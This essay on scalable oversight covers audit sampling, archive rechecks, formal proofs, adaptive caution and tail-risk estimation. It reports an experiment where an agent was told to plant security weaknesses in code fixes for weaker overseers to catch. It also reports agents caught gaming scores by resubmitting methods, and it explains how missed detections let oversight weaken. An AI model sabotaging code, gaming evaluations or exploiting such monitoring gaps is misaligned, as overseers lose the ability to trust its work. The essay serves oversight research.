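Auditors draw outputs at random, so they can catch errors that nobody suspected. They compare each output with the right answer, which they establish separately. If they check 2% of outputs and recognise 90% of the errors in them, the detection probability is 1.8%, and the learner makes about 56 mistakes for each correction. If it needs ten corrections, it makes at most about 560 mistakes on average, by the M/p limit.

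This chance stays the same no matter how capable the learner becomes, as long as the auditors keep checking 2% of its output and still have the ground truth. But their work grows with that output. If the code-writing model produces 10,000 changes in its first year and doubles its output every year, the auditors must check 200 changes in the first year and 102,400 in the tenth.

Checking a larger share of outputs doesn't necessarily mean each catch takes more effort. The table shows the average effort needed to catch a flaw that affects 1% of outputs.

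| Share of outputs audited | Outputs before the catch | Mistakes before the catch | Audits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5,556 | 56 | 111 |
| 20% | 556 | 5.6 | 111 |
| 100% | 111 | 1.1 | 111 |

A higher audit rate means the same audits happen earlier, which prevents most of the mistakes. The extra work comes later, when the auditors keep checking at that rate though there may be nothing left to find. Bodkin and colleagues also calculated that each catch takes more audits as errors become rarer.

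Random selection can reveal errors that an ordinary review has missed. *SALUS* (2026) took a random sample of 200 of the 1,534 development tasks in BIRD, a test of how well AI systems turn plain questions into database queries. Checking each by hand, it found errors in 68, or 34%. The true share of faulty development tasks is probably between 27% and 41%. BIRD's maintainers had done their own manual review and published an update in November 2025, but it changed only 21 of those 68 tasks.

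The *SALUS* researchers labelled the tasks by their own judgement, so their count would leave out any error they couldn't recognise. If auditors judge a learner's work in the same way, their 90% accuracy may fall as the learner outgrows them, and the audit would then lose its main advantage. An insurer can avoid this by comparing a sample of premiums with sums it has already settled under the contracts.

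In other fields, obtaining the ground truth takes a lot of time and expert work. First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on hard mathematics, needed two or three referees for each of the ten problems in its second round, according to Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact*. Scientific American reports that the referees met for two days to speed up refereeing, which usually takes half a year or more for a mathematical proof. Some answers were still borderline. For the safety questions that worry Bowkis and colleagues, the ground truth may not be available in time.

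### Checking old work with newer overseers

A company that stores its learner's outputs can inspect them again when it has a better overseer. That overseer has a better chance of finding errors in them, because the old outputs stay the same while the learner improves.

Rechecking old work can help an overseer who falls further behind every round. Suppose the learner and the overseer start level, and in each round the learner gains 80 Elo points of skill while the overseer gains 40. By round 20, the overseer is 800 points behind and has a 1% chance of catching an error in new work. The chances of catching an error in each round's new work have a finite sum, so a flaw may escape if the overseer inspects only new work. But at round 40 the overseer reaches the level that the learner had at round 20. If each new version of the overseer takes a fresh, independent look at an output from round 20,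 the chance that at least one has caught the error by round 40 is 98%. The chance of catching the error in an old output rises towards certainty with each new look, so the sum of these chances has no limit.

The delay also grows, because the overseer doesn't reach the learner's round-100 level until round 200. The learner can keep making the same mistake until then.

Rechecking the whole archive every year may take less work than it seems. If output doubles annually, the work from all earlier years adds up to slightly less than the current year's, so a full recheck roughly doubles the reviewing. The recheck needs a better overseer or new information, since the models that Tao and colleagues tested gained almost nothing by reconsidering alone.

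Epoch AI's FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems for testing models, shows how much a later review can find. When Epoch released the collection, it estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reported that by October 2025 Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check them. In June, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the collection, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026).

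Mathematicians wrote these problems, so the AI systems were helping to find human errors. Epoch also doesn't separate the effect of better AI reviewers from that of a more thorough search. Still, most of these faults had escaped earlier checks.

The corrections came after people had already drawn conclusions from the faulty version. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models ranked similarly on the corrected version but all scored higher, so the earlier scores had understated their ability. In October 2025, Epoch had assumed an error rate of 10% and concluded that about a fifth of the problems in the three easier tiers were likely out of reach for models at the time. Models had solved 57% of the problems in those tiers at least once. Epoch later corrected or removed about 43% of the problems in the same tiers, and the two shares add up to almost 100%. Faulty problems may therefore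 explain much of the apparent limit, although a model can sometimes give the expected answer to a faulty problem.

A misleading score does limited damage, but if the error was a wrong dose of medicine or a fatal action by an AI system, finding it in the archive later can help only to prevent the next one.

### Checks that don't depend on the author's skill

Some checks work equally well on the output of weak and strong learners. For example, a mathematician can write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step. A cleverer author can't get an invalid step past the computer by making it more persuasive, so the capability gap doesn't affect the chance of catching it.

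The program verifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so someone must check that this statement expresses the intended problem. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes a collection of 68 problems stated in Lean. An existing Google project had already formalised 50, and Epoch had AI formalise the other 18. These passed an initial review, but Epoch warns that there may be errors because its staff are not Lean experts.

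A formal statement is usually much shorter than its proof, so people may be able to check statements long after they can no longer follow the proofs. But if they miss an error in a statement, the program that checks the proof won't find it. If the company's specification says to divide annual premiums by 365, a formal proof will confirm that the code does so, even though the result is wrong in leap years.

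Software tests have a similar limit. All 90 code changes in the Django study described earlier had passed the ordinary tests, but 55 were wrong. Running those tests again, however many times, would have caught none of the 55. A new test can catch a flaw the old ones missed, but somebody has to think of the test.

Automatic checks can also reject correct answers, and these false alarms make up a growing share of all rejections as the learner makes fewer errors. If a check catches every error but also rejects 5% of correct answers, then when the learner is wrong 1% of the time, only about one rejection in six is a real error.

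In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts audited 152 cases from three sets of physics problems drawn from public sources and attributed only four to errors by the model. The other 148 came from faulty problems or faulty grading. After the researchers excluded flawed questions and corrected the grading, the models' scores rose by 46 percentage points on average, to between 85% and 95%. Training a model on the original grades would often have penalized correct answers.

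### Learners that ask for help

A learner that accurately estimates its uncertainty can send its doubtful cases to the overseer, who then has far fewer outputs to inspect. This matters most when a single mistake could be fatal, because a later audit would be too late.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* studies a learner whose only feedback comes from asking a mentor what to do. The mentor follows a fixed rule, and the paper assumes that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. In the worst case, a learner that asks in a shrinking share of rounds is still almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

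If the mentor's rule belongs to a known collection that is learnable in Littlestone's sense, the paper gives an algorithm for which both the share of rounds in which the learner asks for help and the total added risk of catastrophe shrink to zero as the run gets longer. Earlier methods, including those of Cohen and colleagues, used Bayesian inference to decide when to ask, which requires that the learner's list of possible worlds include the true one or something close to it, and that the calculations be manageable.

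The guarantee is relative to the mentor. If the mentor has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in each round, it has only about a 37% chance of getting through a million rounds safely, and so does a learner that matches it.

The assumption about similar situations can also fail. Two insurance contracts may differ by a single clause about the length of the year. If the code-writing model treats the second as a copy of the first, it will confidently make the 365-day error without requesting help.

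### Oversight that adjusts itself

Instead of waiting for the learner to ask, a developer can make it more cautious after each mistake. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give a method with a mathematical guarantee. It assumes that a safe fallback is always available, such as doing nothing. Each decision goes through these steps:

1. The learner proposes several actions and scores how useful each would be.
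2. A group of overseers scores every action and the fallback. An action's penalty is the total difference between its scores and the fallback's.
3. The system multiplies the penalty by a caution setting, λ, subtracts the result from the action's usefulness, and picks the action with the highest total.
4. If the action does harm, λ goes up. If it doesn't, λ goes down slightly.

The developer chooses a target rate of harm, α. With a target of 5% and the step size used in one experiment, λ rises by 0.285 after a harmful action and falls by 0.015 after a safe one. It therefore takes 19 safe actions to offset each harmful one, which holds harm to about one action in 20. Under the theorem, the average harm exceeds α by at most a fixed amount divided by the number of rounds, even if an opponent chooses the situations.

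In that experiment, an AI agent wrote three fixes for each of 300 real software problems. Half the time, the researchers told it to hide a security weakness in the most thorough fix. Ten calls to a weaker model acted as overseers. Without oversight, the system chose a fix with a planted weakness 55% of the time and solved 29% of the problems. With a 5% target, it chose one exactly 5% of the time but solved only 14.3% of the problems. The fallback alone solved 12%, so the method lost most of the benefit of the stronger fixes.

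The theorem assumes that somebody observes the exact harm after every action. Overman and Bayati show that it still holds with a limited delay and with random noise that averages out. But missed errors don't average out, because every miss makes the learner look safer than it is. If an overseer records each harmful action with probability p and counts the rest as safe, the method keeps the recorded rate of harm at or below α, but the true rate can be as high as α/p. The table applies this to a 5% target and the 55% rate from the experiment.

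| Share of harmful actions recorded | Highest long-run rate of harm |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 25% | 20% |
| 10% | 50% |
| Below 9% | 55%, as if there were no oversight |

In the last row, the recorded rate stays below 5% even when the learner acts freely, so the system keeps lowering λ until no safeguard is left. A falling chance of detection would therefore make the system more permissive just when the developer needed it to be stricter. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the right answers often arrive infrequently or come from a fallible judge, and that the method is less suited to very rare catastrophes.

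### Corrections that remove a whole class of flaws

A developer can also use each caught error to teach the model something broader. If the reviewer reports the 365-day error, the developer could teach the model only about that calculation or teach it to look up the conventions of any industry it writes code for. The broader lesson might also remove errors about bond interest and payroll that nobody has caught.

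Removing a cause that several flaws share can greatly reduce the number that escape. In the earlier example of ten flaws, each with a 1/2 chance of never being caught, five escape on average. If all ten have one underlying cause, and the developer removes it once any of them is caught, they survive only if the overseer misses all ten, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. Broader corrections also help when each correction halves the chance of catching the next mistake, because fewer are needed. Ten corrections take 1,023 mistakes on average, while five take 31.

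AI systems can now do some of this repair work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery and claims that a source doesn't support. For each failure, five agents spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, trying them on a small model and sharing the results. The agents saw their scores on three to five public tests but never the test questions.

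For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a test the agents didn't know about. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents worked towards a single test, the improvement didn't generalise, so they seem to have needed several tests for the same failure to remove more than its symptoms.

The agents' best methods also beat experienced researchers' ideas on all seven failures for which the researchers had submitted any. This comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

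But people had already identified and widely studied all ten failures that Chen and colleagues chose, and public tests for them existed. The experiment therefore shows that agents can repair known failures, but it doesn't test whether they can discover new ones. Chen and colleagues write, "Without benchmarks, AARs have nothing to hill-climb against", where AARs are the automated researchers. For future work, they propose a tool that turns a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a test, but someone would still have to find those examples.

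The agents also needed an overseer. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly cases where an agent resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance. The true number could be higher, since the count includes only the cheating the monitor recognised.

Better repair reduces the number of corrections a learner needs, and so the number of mistakes it makes on the way. It doesn't change the chance of catching an unnoticed flaw that is unrelated to any known flaw.

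### Estimating the risk of a failure nobody has seen

Unless the learner asks first, all these remedies depend on an error appearing. A developer would like to know the risk of a rare catastrophe without seeing an example. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes calculating that risk from the model's internal structure.

Suppose a model acts catastrophically only when 20 internal features are all active at once, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the chance that all 20 are active is (1/100)^20, or 10^(−40). No realistic amount of testing would find an example, but someone who understood the features could still estimate the risk. The estimate depends heavily on the independence assumption. If the 20 features always became active together, the risk would be 1%.

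Real networks don't come with a list of such features, so the researchers describe the inputs by a probability distribution and approximate how each layer of the network changes it. From the distribution at the last layer, they estimate the probability of a catastrophe. In the reported experiments, this approach did not beat methods based on *importance sampling*, in which a tester draws unusual inputs more often and then corrects the estimate to account for this.

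The approach also needs a catastrophe detector, a program that decides whether a given action would be catastrophic. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to build one that catches nearly every catastrophe and still allows the model to be useful. The detector would also miss any error that no overseer can recognise, so the estimated risk would be too low.

### Slower growth in capability

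Developers could also slow how fast the learner improves. In the earlier Elo example, where the gap widens by 40 points a round, a flaw present from the start has a 1 in 50 chance of never being caught. At 20 points a round, that chance falls to about 1 in 1,800.

Slower growth helps much less with flaws that appear later. If a flaw first appears when the gap is already 800 points, the slower pace lowers its chance of escaping detection only from 95% to 91%, though it doubles the time the gap takes to get that wide.

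Since any steady widening of the gap between model and overseers lets some flaws escape, a developer could hold back each new model until the overseers can catch a set share of its errors, measured against the ground truth. The developer would go without the better model's work in the meantime and might fall behind competitors who didn't wait. The pause would have to be long enough for the overseers to improve, because a fixed delay before every release would only make the same decline in detection take longer.
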